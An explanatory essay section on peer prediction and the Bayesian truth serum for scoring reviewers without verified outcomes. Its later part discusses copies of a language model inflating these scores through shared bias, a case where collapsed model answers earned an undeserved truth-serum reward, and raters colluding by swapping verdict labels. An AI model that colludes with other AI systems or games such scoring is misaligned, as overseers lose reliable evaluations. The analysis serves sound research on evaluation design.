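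### Rewarding honesty without an outcome

If a repository could score reviewers against one another, they wouldn't have to wait for readers or laboratories, but paying them to agree doesn't work. In an example adapted from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), half of the scientific claims are sound, and reviewers like 85 per cent of the sound ones and 45 per cent of the others. A reviewer who dislikes a claim should still expect a 54 per cent chance that the next reviewer will like it, so if she is paid to agree, she will say that she liked it.

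Peer prediction, the method that Miller and colleagues propose, turns a reviewer's report into a forecast of the next reviewer's report. "Dislike" becomes a 54 per cent forecast that the next reviewer will like the claim, and "like" becomes a 71 per cent forecast. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, then grades the forecast against what the next reviewer reports. If the first reviewer disliked the claim, an honest report gives her an expected Brier score of 0.249, and a false one gives her 0.280. Lower scores are better, so she can expect to do better by reporting honestly, as long as the next reviewer is honest too.

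However, if all the reviewers agree to say "like" every time, each scores 0.08, while honest reviewers average 0.22. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that honesty typically isn't the highest-scoring arrangement in peer prediction, and modify the method so that it is. Scoring also requires knowing in advance how often reviewers like sound and unsound claims, and this information may not be available for a repository of new results.

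The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't need that knowledge. It asks each reviewer for a verdict and for a prediction of how many others will give each verdict. Verdicts that turn out more common than predicted earn a bonus of

ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose reviewers predict that 20 per cent will doubt a claim, and 35 per cent do. Each doubter earns ln(0.35/0.20), or 0.56, and everyone else gets ln(0.65/0.80), or −0.21. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

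The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A reviewer who doubts the claim will expect doubt to be more common than other reviewers predict, so she expects an honest answer to earn the bonus. This could encourage criticism, because a minority view can earn the bonus. MagMell would include such a score once a paper had at least five assessments.

The serum has worked with people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes questionnaires that asked participants which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, and participants who were paid according to their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of these.

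### When the raters are copies

Both methods assume that reviewers judge each claim independently and so agree mainly because of its quality. Copies of one language model also agree for other reasons, such as a shared bias toward confident writing.

Some later versions of peer prediction compare reviewers across several claims to stop them from saying "like" every time. A simple version scores two reviewers by how often they agree on the same claim minus how often their verdicts match on different claims. Reviewers who like everything score zero. Honest reviewers in the earlier example agree on the same claim 62.5 per cent of the time and match on different claims 54.5 per cent of the time, so they score 0.08. But two copies of the same reviewer that always reach the same verdict, right or wrong, score 0.455. That is more than five times the score of equally accurate independent reviewers,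 even though the copies haven't colluded or lied.

The truth serum has a similar weakness. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies it to groups of 64 answers from a language model. In one group, the answers had collapsed onto a single option but the predictions hadn't, and the group received a high score instead of zero. If all 64 answers call a claim sound and the predicted share is 80 per cent, each earns a bonus of ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, whether or not the claim is sound. The score for predictions offsets some of this bonus, or all of it if the two scores have equal weight. Even with independent raters, the serum's guarantee holds only for a large group, and the size required depends on prior beliefs that the scorer doesn't know.

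Deliberate collusion is harder to rule out. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models without a stronger model as judge, but its theorems cover only a model that deceives alone. Raters could also agree to swap the words "sound" and "unsound" and otherwise report faithfully. In *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove that a large class of methods that have no information about the raters' prior beliefs can never reward honesty strictly more than every arrangement of this kind.

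Designers can at least make lazy collusion less profitable than honesty. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), raters who all give the same uninformative answer still have no individual reason to change it, but they earn nothing.

Forcing a detailed opinion into a yes or no causes problems even among honest, independent raters. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies raters who have a degree of confidence but can report only one of two answers. For several well-known methods, most of the arrangements that were stable under the usual assumptions were no longer stable in this setting.

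*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse* (2016) argues for checking a limited share of ratings against the truth instead of using peer prediction. A repository could send a few randomly chosen claims to a laboratory and base its reviewers' Brier scores on those alone. Reviewers wouldn't know which claims the laboratory would test, so they would have a reason to be honest about all of them, and they would gain nothing by agreeing with one another. The repository could use each test to score everyone who reviewed that claim. Random selection would also include some of the criticised papers that hardly anyone reads, so critics would sometimes find out whether they were right.
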